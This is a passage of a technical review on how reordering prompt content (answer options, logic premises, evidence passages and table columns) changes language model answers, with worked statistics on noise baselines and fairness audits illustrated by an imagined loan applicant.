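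The baseline rate at which answers change on repeat runs varies widely between systems. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) found that repeat runs changed 0.52% of decisions, while swapping two answer options changed 38% to 73% of them in models without special training for such decisions. Noise can't explain a gap that large. In two of the three closed models that Ok and colleagues checked, however, reordering the options changed the answer about as often as repeating the question did.

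If the order does have an effect, Ana's chance of approval is $p_1$ in one order and $p_2$ in the other. One run of each will disagree with probability

$$p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1) = p_1 + p_2 - 2p_1p_2.$$

The baseline is the average of the two orders' own disagreement rates, $2p_1(1-p_1)$ and $2p_2(1-p_2)$, which comes to $p_1 + p_2 - p_1^2 - p_2^2$. Subtracting it leaves

$$p_1^2 + p_2^2 - 2p_1p_2 = (p_1 - p_2)^2.$$

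Suppose Ana's chance of getting a loan is 0.8 under one order and 0.6 under the other. Runs in different orders disagree 44% of the time, and runs in the same order disagree 40% of the time on average. The excess is only 4 points, but changing the order changes Ana's chance by 20 points, so a small excess in flips does not rule out a large effect on an individual.

It is better to estimate $p_1$ and $p_2$ directly, from the model's probabilities or from many runs. If the two are 0.8 and 0.6, the standard error of the estimated difference is 20 percentage points with 10 runs in each order, as large as the difference itself, and about 6 points with 100 runs in each.

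The calculation also shows why a tester should repeat both versions of the prompt. Repeating only the order in which Ana has a 0.8 chance gives a baseline of 32% and an apparent excess of 12 points. Repeating only the other order gives a baseline of 48% and an apparent excess of minus 4 points. Jiang and Zhai repeated only the original version and say repeating both would be a stronger control.

### Ties and distorted preferences

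When a model picks Ana in one order and Tom in the other, it may have no preference between them, so position decides the choice. It may also prefer one of them, but the order effect is strong enough to reverse that preference. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) calls the first case tie-breaking and the second distortion. It treats tie-breaking as relatively harmless, whereas distortion can make the model choose the worse candidate.

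Yin and colleagues call a preference robust if the same candidate wins in both orders. If the winner changes, the model is either indifferent or has a fragile preference, which is real but can be reversed by the order. These two cases look the same at temperature 0, so the researchers raise the temperature and count how often each candidate wins.

Their worked example shows why this helps. In it, the model scores Tom at 5 and Ana at 5.1, and adds 0.2 for whoever comes first. At temperature 0, Tom wins when he is first (5.2 against 5.1), and Ana wins when she is first (5.3 against 5). A higher temperature then adds noise to the first candidate's score, with every value between −0.4 and 0.4 equally likely.

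| | Tom first | Ana first |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate's score | 5.2 + noise | 5.3 + noise |
| Second candidate's score | 5.1 | 5 |
| First candidate wins if the noise is at least | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Probability that the first candidate wins | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 | 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 |

Ana wins with probability 0.875 when she is first and 0.375 when she is second, an average of 0.625. If the model valued both applicants at 5, whoever came first would win with probability 0.75, and each would average 0.5. An average above 0.5 therefore suggests a fragile preference for Ana. The preference would be robust at temperature 0 only if the difference in value exceeded the bonus of 0.2.

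Yin and colleagues tried this on three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. They asked each model to choose between two paint colours for a child's room, using four pairs that ranged from good choices to poor ones. At temperature 0, position decided at least 98% of the choices in each of the twelve combinations of model and pair. At temperature 1, eight of the twelve showed a statistically significant preference for one colour, so in those eight the order had overridden a preference at temperature 0 and not just broken a tie.

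This inference assumes that both options get the same bonus for coming first. If the model scored Ana and Tom equally apart from order, but Ana's bonus was 0.3 and Tom's was 0.2, Ana would still win 56% of the time. The assumption may not always hold, since Yin and colleagues themselves found that the direction of position bias depended on the quality of the options. Many newer models also don't let testers set the temperature, although a tester who can see the model's probabilities doesn't need to.

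*Consider, Then Choose* offers a check that doesn't depend on temperature. It had a model judge each option separately, so that order played no part, and used the results to measure how certain the model was. If order only broke ties, it would not change near-certain choices. The flip rate was over a third when certainty was below 0.8, and 7% when it was 0.999 or more. Most flips thus occur where the model is unsure, but ties don't easily explain the 7% flip rate among near-certain choices.

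### Measures specific to fairness

An auditor who tests a model for demographic bias in only one order may mistake an order effect for bias, or miss bias that the order conceals. The solution is to vary both and report the two effects on the same scale. Suppose the bank's model gives these invented probabilities of approval to Ana and to a double who differs only in being Irish:

| | Nationality first | Nationality last | Average |
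|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian Ana | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Irish Ana | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.65 | |

The demographic effect is 7 points (0.64 − 0.57) and the order effect is 9 points (0.65 − 0.56). An audit that only placed nationality first would have reported a demographic gap of 12 points, and one that only placed it last would have reported a gap of 2 points.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues use the same approach with 1,508 pairs of sentences, one of which is more stereotypical than the other. They ask a model whether sentence 1 is more stereotypical than sentence 2, then swap the sentences and ask again. Let $q^{(0)}$ be the probability that the model identifies the stereotypical sentence when it comes first, and $q^{(1)}$ the probability when it comes second. They report

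$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(q^{(0)} + q^{(1)}\big), \qquad \delta = q^{(0)} - q^{(1)},$$

where $s$ measures the response to the stereotype and $\delta$ the effect of order. In the most extreme case, the probability was 1.00 in one order and 0.005 in the other. The average is 0.50, the same as guessing, but an audit in a single order would have found either a perfect response to stereotypes or none. A high $s$ is weak evidence of bias in any case, because a model can recognise a stereotype without acting on it.

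For comparisons between people, Yin and colleagues convert both effects to Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}.$$

Here $p_2$ is 0.5, the rate without any bias. GPT-4o-mini chose the woman in 55.7% of comparisons between a man and a woman, which gives an *h* of 0.11. If it had chosen the first candidate 75% of the time, the *h* for position would be 0.52. The design has to be counterbalanced, with each name appearing with each CV and in each position, so that an advantage for women can't come from better CVs or earlier places. To check that one effect was larger than the other, Yin and colleagues resampled their data 10,000 times and calculated the difference between the two values of *h* each time. Order had the larger effect in all three models.

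A model can also be more sensitive to order for some groups than for others. In the table above, moving nationality to the end raises Brazilian Ana's chance by 14 points and Irish Ana's by 4. Across many applicants, an auditor can measure this as the difference between two groups' flip rates, $F_A - F_B$.

Standard tests of group fairness can miss such a difference. Suppose the bank approves 60 of 100 Brazilian applicants and 60 of 100 Irish applicants in each of two orders, so demographic parity holds both times. Changing the order might still turn 10 Brazilian applicants' approvals into rejections and 10 others' rejections into approvals, but only 2 each way among Irish applicants. The flip rates would then be 20% and 4%. As with GPT-5-mini's accuracy, the totals stay the same because the changes cancel out.

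A gap in flip rates does not prove that the order affects one group's scores more. Xie and Alanwar model a decision as a cut-off applied to a hidden score. If a small share $D$ of the variation in scores comes from the arrangement of the prompt, the flip rate is approximately

$$F \approx \frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\pi}\, e^{-h^2/2},$$

where $h$ is now the distance between the average score and the cut-off, in standard deviations. Because of the square root, small changes in scores flip many decisions. When the average score is at the cut-off, a $D$ of 1% flips 4.5% of decisions, and a $D$ of 10% flips 14.4%.

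A group's flip rate also depends on how close its scores are to the cut-off, which matters when comparing groups. With a $D$ of 1%, a group whose average score is at the cut-off has a flip rate of 4.5%, while a group whose average is one standard deviation above it has a flip rate of 2.7%, even if the order moves both groups' scores equally. Rerunning the same prompt also changes the answer more often for people near the cut-off. An auditor should therefore subtract each group's own noise baseline from its flip rate, and report the group's average change in approval probability alongside the flip rate.

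## Reordering clauses, premises and evidence

Most tests of reordered statements use questions with a known answer, such as logic puzzles or medical exam questions, rather than decisions about people. Early tests found that reordering greatly reduced accuracy. In tests of recent models, reordering has had effects ranging from almost none to changing the answers to half of the questions, and much of that variation comes from how researchers set up the tests.

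### Examples and answer options

Some of the earliest evidence comes from few-shot prompts, which show a model several solved examples before the question. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models four film reviews labelled positive or negative, then asked them to label a new one. The models were right more than 85% of the time with some of the 24 possible orders, but only about 50% of the time with others, which is no better than guessing. A bad order usually led the model to give most reviews the same label. An order that worked well for one model could fail with another, as when the same order scored 88.7% with the largest version of GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next largest.

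*Order Matters* (2025), which compares the effect of example order with that of example choice, also found it hard to identify an order that works everywhere. But example order does not matter on every task. Paruchuri and colleagues found no effect from reordering solved examples of school mathematics in their 2026 tests.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions. They reported gaps of about 13 to 75 percentage points between scores with the best and worst orders of the answer options. On a set of logic questions, GPT-4 scored 92.3% in the original order, 97.3% in the best and 84.2% in the worst.

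These gaps overstate the risk in ordinary use. The researchers used the right answers to choose the best and worst order separately for each question, so any question the model got right in some orders and wrong in others widened the gap. They conjecture that the effect occurs when the model is uncertain between two or three plausible options and position bias determines which one it picks. For one question about items in shops, those options were "overpriced" and "expensive".

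### Premises in the order of the proof

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, reordered the statements in logic problems given to models. Each problem lists some facts, some rules of the form "if X, then Y", and a conclusion to prove. In one problem, Alice has several made-up properties, including "feg" and "tess". Under one rule, anyone who is feg and tess is also "rabe". Under another, anyone who is rabe is "thoxe", and further rules lead to the conclusion that Alice is "wozz". GPT-4-turbo found the proof when the rules appeared in the order the proof uses them. When the researchers shuffled the rules, it answered that it could not establish "fum", the property one step before "wozz".

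Every conclusion was provable, and an answer counted as right only if each step of the proof was valid. The proofs needed between 4 and 12 rules, with 200 problems at each length, and some versions added 5 or 10 irrelevant rules. Chen and colleagues measured how closely each order followed the proof with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of rules:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the proof's order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

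It is 1 for the proof's own order, −1 for the exact reverse, and about 0 for an unrelated order. With 12 rules and no irrelevant ones, the models gave valid proofs for these shares of the problems:

| Order of the rules | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L | GPT-3.5-turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the proof (τ = 1) | 96.5% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% |
| τ = 0.5 | 76.0% | 74.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
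| τ = 0 | 82.0% | 65.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| τ = −0.5 | 84.5% | 59.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Exact reverse (τ = −1) | 84.0% | 57.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

PaLM 2-L's accuracy was 30.5 points lower with its worst rule order than with its best. On problems with fewer rules, GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro fell from over 65% with their best order to below 25% with their worst. All four models did best when the rules followed the order of the proof. GPT-4-turbo handled reversed rules about as well as most shuffled ones, whereas PaLM 2-L did worst with reversed rules. Adding irrelevant rules widened the gaps between orders.

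The models' most common mistake was inventing facts, which they sometimes did because they tended to apply the rules in the order listed, even when the next rule needed a fact not yet established. PaLM 2-L invented facts in 8.5% of its answers when the rules followed the proof's order and in 30.0% when they were reversed. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models' left-to-right design, or patterns learned from training text, could explain why they do better with the proof's order.

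The same researchers reordered the sentences of 220 school mathematics problems. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills, ending up with 240 of them. The reordered version mentions the lost bills last but still states that he lost them on the way home. One model subtracted the 10 bills at the end and answered 290.

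Across all 220 problems, accuracy fell by 7 to 16 points depending on the model, with GPT-4-turbo falling 9 points, from 94.1% to 85.0%. These drops are weaker evidence than the logic results because the researchers used a program to search for orders that made a model fail and could base the new versions on them. A random new order would probably lower accuracy less.

### Reordering compared with rewording

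Jiang and Zhai asked newer models simpler questions about who is standing in front of whom. Each prompt compares neighbours in a line of 4 to 1,024 people, for example "Bob is in front of Cara, Amy is in front of Bob, Cara is in front of Dan." The question is then about the two people at the ends, here Amy and Dan. Their main test changed order and wording together, but they also changed each separately in further runs on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. "Same answer" in the table is the share of problems on which the model repeated its answer to the original prompt.

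| What changed | GPT-4.1: accuracy | GPT-4.1: same answer | GPT-5: accuracy | GPT-5: same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.4% | 96.4% | 95.0% | 93.7% |
| Order of the statements | 93.2% | 92.6% | 93.6% | 91.1% |
| Wording of every statement | 84.1% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 81.4% |
| Both | 84.1% | 79.7% | 82.9% | 81.2% |

In Jiang and Zhai's tests, reshuffling alone changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. When they instead reworded every statement from "in front of" to "behind", accuracy was a further 9.1 points lower for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.

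The original prompts already listed the statements in random order, so reshuffling them should leave average accuracy about the same even if order matters. The share of matching answers is more informative. Compared with running the same prompt again, reshuffling lowered this share by 3.8 points for GPT-4.1, 2.6 points for GPT-5, and between 2.3 and 7.9 points across all the GPT models in this test. Even GPT-4.1's 3.8 points could mean that order shifts its chance of answering "yes" by 19 points on every problem, or that it completely reverses the answer on about 4% of problems and doesn't affect the rest.

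### Reasoning effort

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 answered these questions with little or no reasoning. Jiang and Zhai also tested GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons in text before answering. In this test the two versions of each problem differed in both order and wording.

| Reasoning effort | Same answer, 4 to 1,024 people | Same answer, 2,048 people | Accuracy at 2,048 people, original version | Accuracy at 2,048 people, changed version |
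|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 60.5% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 96.0% | 82.5% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 98.4% | 68.5% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| High | 99.4% | 67.0% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

With up to 1,024 people, the model's answers to the two versions matched 79.2% of the time without reasoning, 98.4% at medium effort and 99.4% at high effort. As a noise baseline, answers to repeats of the same prompt matched 90.3% of the time without reasoning and 98.8% at medium effort. Medium effort therefore reduced the gap between the baseline and the two versions from 11 points to 0.4.

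At 2,048 people, agreement at high effort fell to 67.0%, but these problems differed from the shorter ones in which statements were reworded as well as in the length of the line. In the shorter problems, the reworded statements all described people at one end of the line. In the longest ones, the researchers decided at random whether to reword each statement, so the two wordings were mixed throughout.

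The change in wording probably lowered accuracy more than the change in order did. Both versions listed the statements in random order, so order alone should leave average accuracy about equal. Yet the high-effort model scored 94.0% on the original version and 65.0% on the changed one. At this length, agreement between the two versions was highest at low effort, partly because the model gave the same wrong answer to both versions of about a third of the problems.

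Reasoning also helped Gemini 3.1 Pro with reordered evidence, but only on hard questions. When Paruchuri and colleagues raised its reasoning limit from about 1,000 tokens to 24,000, its flip rate on difficult medical questions fell from 41% to 28%. On easier questions with reordered answer options, the rate stayed between 8% and 12% at every limit. The Llama model in *A, B, C, or Stable?* flipped about as often with reasoning as without it. More reasoning can reduce order effects, but a bank could not assume that it had removed them.

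### Evidence, documents and images

Paruchuri and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests in May 2026. Their 18 models all accept images as well as text. Six were closed models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 12 had downloadable weights. In one example, three orders of the same evidence about the actress Freida Pinto led to three different film titles, only one of them right. The researchers reordered five kinds of material and counted a flip if any of six orders changed the answer:

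| What moved | Average of 18 models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 36% | 11% | 13% | 9% |
| Passages of evidence | 41% | 13% | 24% | 23% |
| Ranked search results | 26% | 8% | 11% | 26% |
| Images | 24% | 10% | 13% | 15% |
| Text and images together | 50% | 25% | 26% | 24% |

Passages of evidence are the closest match to the statements about Ana. Even the three strong models in the table changed between 13% and 24% of their answers when the passages were reordered.

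More capable models flipped less often. The rank correlation between capability and average flip rate was −0.95, and the smallest model, a 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, flipped in 62% of cases. The correlation may be overstated, because Paruchuri and colleagues estimated capability and flip rates from the same answers, and many of the models belong to the same families.

The rates also include noise, which the researchers measured only for the two Gemini models, at temperature zero. On image questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped in 10% of cases when the order changed and 3% when it stayed the same. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 14% and 10%. On multiple-choice questions, between 51% and 75% of the two models' flip rates exceeded the noise baseline. The Claude and OpenAI models may have had more noise, because they don't accept a temperature setting.

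A model's explanation may not reveal that the order influenced it. Paruchuri and colleagues had Gemini classify 126 changed answers from three sets of questions. Its most common label, given to 58% of them, was that the model had rationalised its choice from the content of the options or evidence. This evidence is tentative because three judge models often disagreed on such labels. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.30, where 1 is perfect. If the pattern holds for loans, the bank could receive a plausible reason for rejecting Ana under one order and an equally plausible reason for approving her under another.

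The models' stated confidence was not a reliable warning either. A stated confidence of 90% implies a 10% risk of error. On medical questions, the flip rates of seven models exceeded the risk implied by their stated confidence by 9 percentage points (Claude Opus 4.7) to 62 (ChatGPT 5.4-mini).

Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *The Order Effect*, tested two older closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, by comparing the original order of several datasets with a shuffled one. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine two kinds of accuracy. Without solved examples in the prompt, the scores changed as follows:

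| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether two sentences mean the same | 0.74 to 0.72 | 0.67 to 0.67 |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 0.53 to 0.50 | 0.56 to 0.51 |
| Finding the most relevant passage | 0.49 to 0.45 | 0.48 to 0.43 |

Adding solved examples did not reliably help. On the choice between two answers, it made GPT-4o mini's drop larger, from 0.55 to 0.48.

Another of their examples shows how an order effect can look like discrimination. They told GPT-4o mini about a son who builds Lego castles from instructions and a daughter who designs Lego gardens, and asked which child was smarter. The model picked whichever child was the first option. They ran each order once, so chance could explain the change, but a tester who had tried only one order might have reported a gender bias.

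### Orders that prevent mistakes

Changing the order can also correct an answer. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave 38 models 383 logic problems built to provoke mistakes that people typically make. Stripped of its story, one problem has two premises. The first is that A or B is true, and the second is that A is either true or false. These premises don't settle whether A is true, because the first would hold if only B were true. Google's small model Gemma 2 9B concluded that A was true, but when the premises were swapped, it correctly said that it could not tell.

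According to the theory behind the problems, people make this mistake because they treat a statement containing "or" as a question with several possible answers. They match the next statement to one of those answers and drop the rest too early. The alternatives they drop can therefore depend on which statement they read first.

Reversing the premises turned between 20% and 88% of these fallacies into correct answers, depending on the model. The figure was 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68% for GPT-4.5, and the effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. Some of these answers would probably have changed on a second run of the same prompt. The researchers had also selected problems whose original order was expected to encourage the fallacy, so reversal had more opportunity to help than to harm. In the Gemma example, the story also changed, from psychic powers to engineered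 organisms.

No order worked well for every model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the same mistake as Gemma on a nearly identical problem, with the statements in the order that Gemma had handled correctly. In Chen and colleagues' tests, PaLM 2-L performed worst when the rules were in reverse order.

### Why the results differ

The measured effect of reordering depends on which orders researchers compare. Chen and colleagues start from the order that makes the proof easiest. GPT-4-turbo scored 12 to 20.5 points lower in the other four orders, but those four scores differed by at most 8.5 points. Shuffling can do less harm when the original order has no such advantage. In *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, He, He and colleagues (2025) shuffled the premises in three standard logic datasets. Average accuracy fell by about 2 points for two Llama models and 0.1 points for a Mistral model. These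 models also had little accuracy to lose, since they scored only 53% to 58% on one dataset where guessing would be right about half the time.

The tasks differ too. Jiang and Zhai ask only about the two people at the ends of the line, so a single statement can be enough. If Amy is at one end and in front of Bob, she is in front of everyone. Chen and colleagues' problems require applying up to 12 rules in the right sequence, and one invented fact invalidates the proof. A few statements about Ana need no such chain of deductions, so their order should have less effect. But if the model is almost undecided about her loan, a small shift is enough to change the outcome, as with "overpriced" and "expensive".

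Longer prompts generally make answers less stable. On Jiang and Zhai's problems, GPT-4.1 gave matching answers to both versions 97.5% of the time when the problem had 4 people, but only 67.3% of the time when it had 1,024. Guan and colleagues also saw larger drops on longer prompts, but those prompts came from different tasks from their shorter ones, so length may not be the cause. Jiang and Zhai kept the task the same, although they changed the wording along with the order.

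Reasoning effort helps explain why the old and new results differ. The models that Chen and colleagues tested wrote out each step of their proofs, but they did not first work through the problem at length, as GPT-5.4 can. Doing so gives a model more chance to find the rule it needs before it answers.

Researchers also count changes differently. Paruchuri and colleagues record a flip when one answer in six differs from the rest, but comparing two of those six orders at random would detect the change only a third of the time. Their flip rates therefore look higher than those from Jiang and Zhai's pairs, even for equally stable models.

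Noise matters most when the reported effect is small. Chen and colleagues' largest drops, of more than 40 points, are too large to be due to chance. Guan and colleagues compared original and shuffled orders without rerunning the same order, so noise could explain their smallest changes, such as GPT-4o's fall from 0.74 to 0.72.

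## Reordering the attributes of one person or record

There is less evidence on reordering one person's attributes than on reordering statements. The most direct test uses sensitive attributes such as religion and ethnicity, but its design makes the results hard to interpret. Studies of tables, in which each attribute is a column, have better controls, but most measure average accuracy rather than whether a particular person's result changes.

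### A direct test of sensitive attributes

Reddy and colleagues tested GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with 17 rules called metamorphic relations (MR1 to MR17). Each rule changes a prompt in a way that should not affect the tone or sentiment of the reply. The researchers wrote 12 question templates and filled each with two to four attributes, which gave 4,700 test cases. One template is a question about how a certain religion, job and language have influenced "your worldview". The researchers also tested ethnicity, political views, social status, marital status and economic condition. Gender and age appear in the paper's illustrations but were not tested.

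Three of the rules move or permute attributes:

| Rule | Original | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| MR9, attribute position | A talented young musician from Japan performs | A musician from Japan, who is young and talented, performs |
| MR11, attribute order | A talented, elderly Japanese chef | An elderly, Japanese, talented chef |
| MR12, order of demographic data | John, a 30-year-old African American software engineer | John, an African American software engineer, 30 years old |

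Only the MR11 example keeps the same descriptive words, and the reordered version sounds unnatural in English. Another rule, MR3, adds an attribute in different places, as in "this young individual" and "this individual, who is young". It compares each version with a prompt that lacks the attribute, so it doesn't isolate the effect of position. MR10 rearranges the context around an attribute, which can change the meaning.

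Small classifiers labelled each reply's sentiment as positive or negative and its tone as happy, sad, angry, fearful or surprised. Reddy and colleagues counted a fairness fault if a label differed between the replies to the original and altered prompts.

For Llama 3, each rule generally produced 1,500 to 2,500 changes of tone but fewer than 500 changes of sentiment. MR12 produced the most changes of tone. For GPT-4, MR4, which removes all the sensitive attributes, produced the most, about 2,200. Across both models, rules that removed or replaced every attribute consistently exposed more faults, while MR9 and MR11 often exposed fewer.

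Reddy and colleagues suggest that MR9 and MR11 expose fewer faults because they change the prompt so little. But MR12 also makes a small change, and it ranked first for tone in Llama 3. The attributes in the templates are all demographic, so MR11 and MR12 should have almost the same effect on them. Rewording or chance could explain the difference in their results.

### How much of the tone change is noise

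Reddy and colleagues collected one reply per test case and reported no noise baseline. They set the temperature to 0.7 but also describe the decoding as deterministic, so it isn't clear whether a rerun would have given the same replies.

If the replies did vary, noise alone could produce thousands of faults. Suppose a question gets a happy reply 75% of the time, a sad one 15% of the time and a surprised one 10% of the time. The probability that two replies to the identical prompt differ in tone is

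$$1 - (0.75^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.10^2) = 0.405.$$

Over 4,700 cases, that comes to about 1,900 changes of tone without any order effect, which is well within the range reported for Llama 3. In GPT-4, the tone changed about 2,000 times with each of three edits (adding several attributes, paraphrasing a sentence, and substituting one attribute for another). These similar counts also suggest that many of the changes come from background variation common to all three.

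In the paper's example of a fault, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether being a Hispanic, widowed lawyer had changed its perspective on life, then asked the same about being a Hispanic, widowed artist. GPT-4 discussed how the lawyer's background might shape a person's views, but answered the question about the artist by explaining that it was an AI without personal experiences. A rerun is necessary because GPT-4 might have given either reply to either question.

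The classifiers add their own errors, since a slight change in wording can move a reply from one emotion label to another. The paper also reports the sentiment results for Llama 3 inconsistently, listing MR4 both among the rules with notably few faults and as the most effective rule. The templates are conversational questions, so even a real change in tone wouldn't show that the model would decide Ana's loan differently.

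Two related studies do not settle the effect of attribute order. *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* (Giramata, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) ranks fairness rules so that testers can first run those most likely to expose faults. The ranking is based on how much each rule's altered prompts differ from the originals, and it improved fault detection by 22% over a random sequence of rules. It is less suited to finding order effects because two of its six measures, which compare the words used and the names mentioned, ignore word order and give a pure reordering a score of zero.

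Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added 21 demographic descriptions to texts that three small models classified by sentiment. The additions violated up to a third of the test rules, and racial descriptions caused most of the violations. This is evidence that a model can respond to the presence of an attribute, but not that it responds to the attribute's position in a list.

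### Records made of numbers

A record with labelled fields can be reordered without rewording. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, tested this with artificial records, each containing ten numbers called X0 to X9. They calculated the outcome to be predicted as

$$Y = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \beta_i X_i + \varepsilon,$$

where the weights $\beta_i$ are fixed numbers between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ is a small random error. The order of the variables can't affect the correct prediction, because a sum is the same in any order.

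The models predicted the outcome for 1,000 new records. GPT-4o-mini did so after seeing 10, 20 or 500 solved examples in the prompt, or after fine-tuning on 4,000. Liu and colleagues then shuffled the variables, using the same new order in every record, and measured the change in average prediction error as a percentage of the original error:

| Model and data | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples | Fine-tuned |
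|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, normally distributed values | 3.46% | 0.08% | 11.68% | 0.07% |
| GPT-4o-mini, skewed values | 1.37% | 8.64% | 10.53% | 3.18% |
| Llama 3 8B, skewed values | 5.28% | 9.75% | not tested | not tested |

More examples did not reliably reduce the effect. For comparison, the change was 0.01% for a random forest, a conventional prediction method that treats each variable as a separate column, and between 0.75% and 3.04% for TabPFN, a transformer built for tables. The study also reports an 82% change in error, but that came from renaming the variables, not reordering them.

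Because changes in individual predictions can cancel out in the average, Liu and colleagues also reran every GPT-4o-mini setting unchanged. They compared how far each of the 1,000 predictions moved on the rerun with how far it moved after the shuffle. Shuffling the variables moved predictions significantly further than rerunning did in every setting, including those where the average error changed by less than 0.1%.

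This is the strongest evidence in these studies that field order alone can change a language model's prediction for an individual record. It can't be used to estimate how many loan decisions would change, because the outcome is a number and the records don't describe people. The variables also have no meaning, and a model may rely more on meaning than on position when the record contains values such as "nurse" and "aged 34".

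Liu and colleagues also found that variables at the beginning and end of each example received more attention in Llama 3 than those in the middle. When the researchers shuffled the variables, whichever ones were then at the ends received the extra attention. This fits the U-shaped influence that the causal mask and residual connections can produce. The study didn't test whether the uneven attention caused the changes in prediction.

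### Columns in a table

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, reordered tables with named columns and asked models questions about their contents. The tables averaged 10 to 12 rows and four or five columns. The researchers always kept the header row first and removed questions that depended on position, such as those about the first or last row. Gemini 2.5 scored each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the correct one, without seeing the table. On WTQ, one of three sets of questions, the average scores were:

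| Model | Original table | Rows and columns shuffled | Rows reversed | Columns reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Reversing the columns is the closest match to reordering a person's attributes. It lowered the scores by 0.09 to 0.16, compared with 0.04 to 0.07 for reversing the rows. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because moving a column changes the text of every row, while moving a row leaves the text within it intact. The effect varied with the questions. On FeTaQA, where most questions involve looking something up, reversing the columns lowered GPT-4o's score by only 0.04.

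The study has no noise baseline, but that matters less for an average score than for a count of changed answers. Randomness affects the original and reordered tables alike, so it should leave the average about the same. A consistent fall in the average suggests that the original order was easier for the models. People who make tables often put names first and related columns next to each other, and models may have learned to expect this.

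The drop may be smaller for a form like Ana's, because a label and its value, such as "Age: 34", move together when the fields are reordered. In these tables, "age" would be in the header and "34" in a later row, so the model would have to match them by position. It would also have to find the right row among several, whereas Ana's form describes only one person.

Dong and colleagues also searched for the most damaging order, which lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score on WTQ to 0.26. In one example, a Llama model correctly identified the sports competition with the highest average attendance. After the search swapped two columns and rearranged the rows, the model no longer gave a proper answer, and its attention to the cell naming the right competition fell by 78%. This search, like Chen and colleagues', looked for orders that made a model fail, so it overstates the risk from an ordinary change of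 layout.

### Models trained on tables

Language models trained specifically to make predictions from tables appear much less sensitive to column order. In *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on a large collection of tables. The resulting model, Tabula-8B, reads each record as a series of short sentences, such as "The precipitation is 1.0."

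Gardner and colleagues shuffled the columns of 32 datasets and tested the model with 0, 8, 16 and 32 solved examples. Average accuracy fell slightly, but the confidence intervals for the original and shuffled versions overlapped at every point. Order may still have had an effect that the test could not clearly detect. As with Dong and colleagues' results, the slight fall may mean that the original column orders were helpful. Gardner and colleagues give the example of a stock's "high" and "low" prices appearing side by side.

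In *Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings*, Schindler, Schambach and Höhne (2026) tested CASE, a system in which a 12-billion-parameter language model turns each record into a vector. A separate model designed for tables then makes the prediction from the original data and a compressed version of this vector.

The researchers ran the system with five column orders. On CARTE, a collection of text-rich datasets, accuracy averaged 81.0% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points and ranged from 80.7% to 81.3%. The differences between orders were not statistically significant. The table model scored only 70.5% without the language model, so the stability can't be explained by the system ignoring the part that is sensitive to order.

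Schindler and colleagues also varied which records the language model saw as background. Across five random selections, accuracy on CARTE had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the same as across column orders. On TextTab, another text-rich collection, they measured how much of the variation in numerical outcomes the predictions explained. This measure varied more with column order (a standard deviation of 1.0 point) than with the choice of background records (0.5), but five runs of each are too few to give the difference much weight.

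Individual decisions could still change, as GPT-5-mini's answers did even though its accuracy barely changed. CARTE's classification tasks have two possible answers, so two column orders that are each 81% accurate could disagree on 0% to 38% of cases, and the published averages aren't enough to narrow that range.

The difference in training may explain why these systems appear more stable than the general models in Dong and colleagues' tests. Tabula-8B and CASE's language model both learned from large numbers of tables with different layouts, which may have taught them to rely on column names. The tasks also differ, because a model can use several attributes to predict an outcome from a whole record, while answering a question about a table may depend on finding a single cell.

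### Personas, patients and credit files

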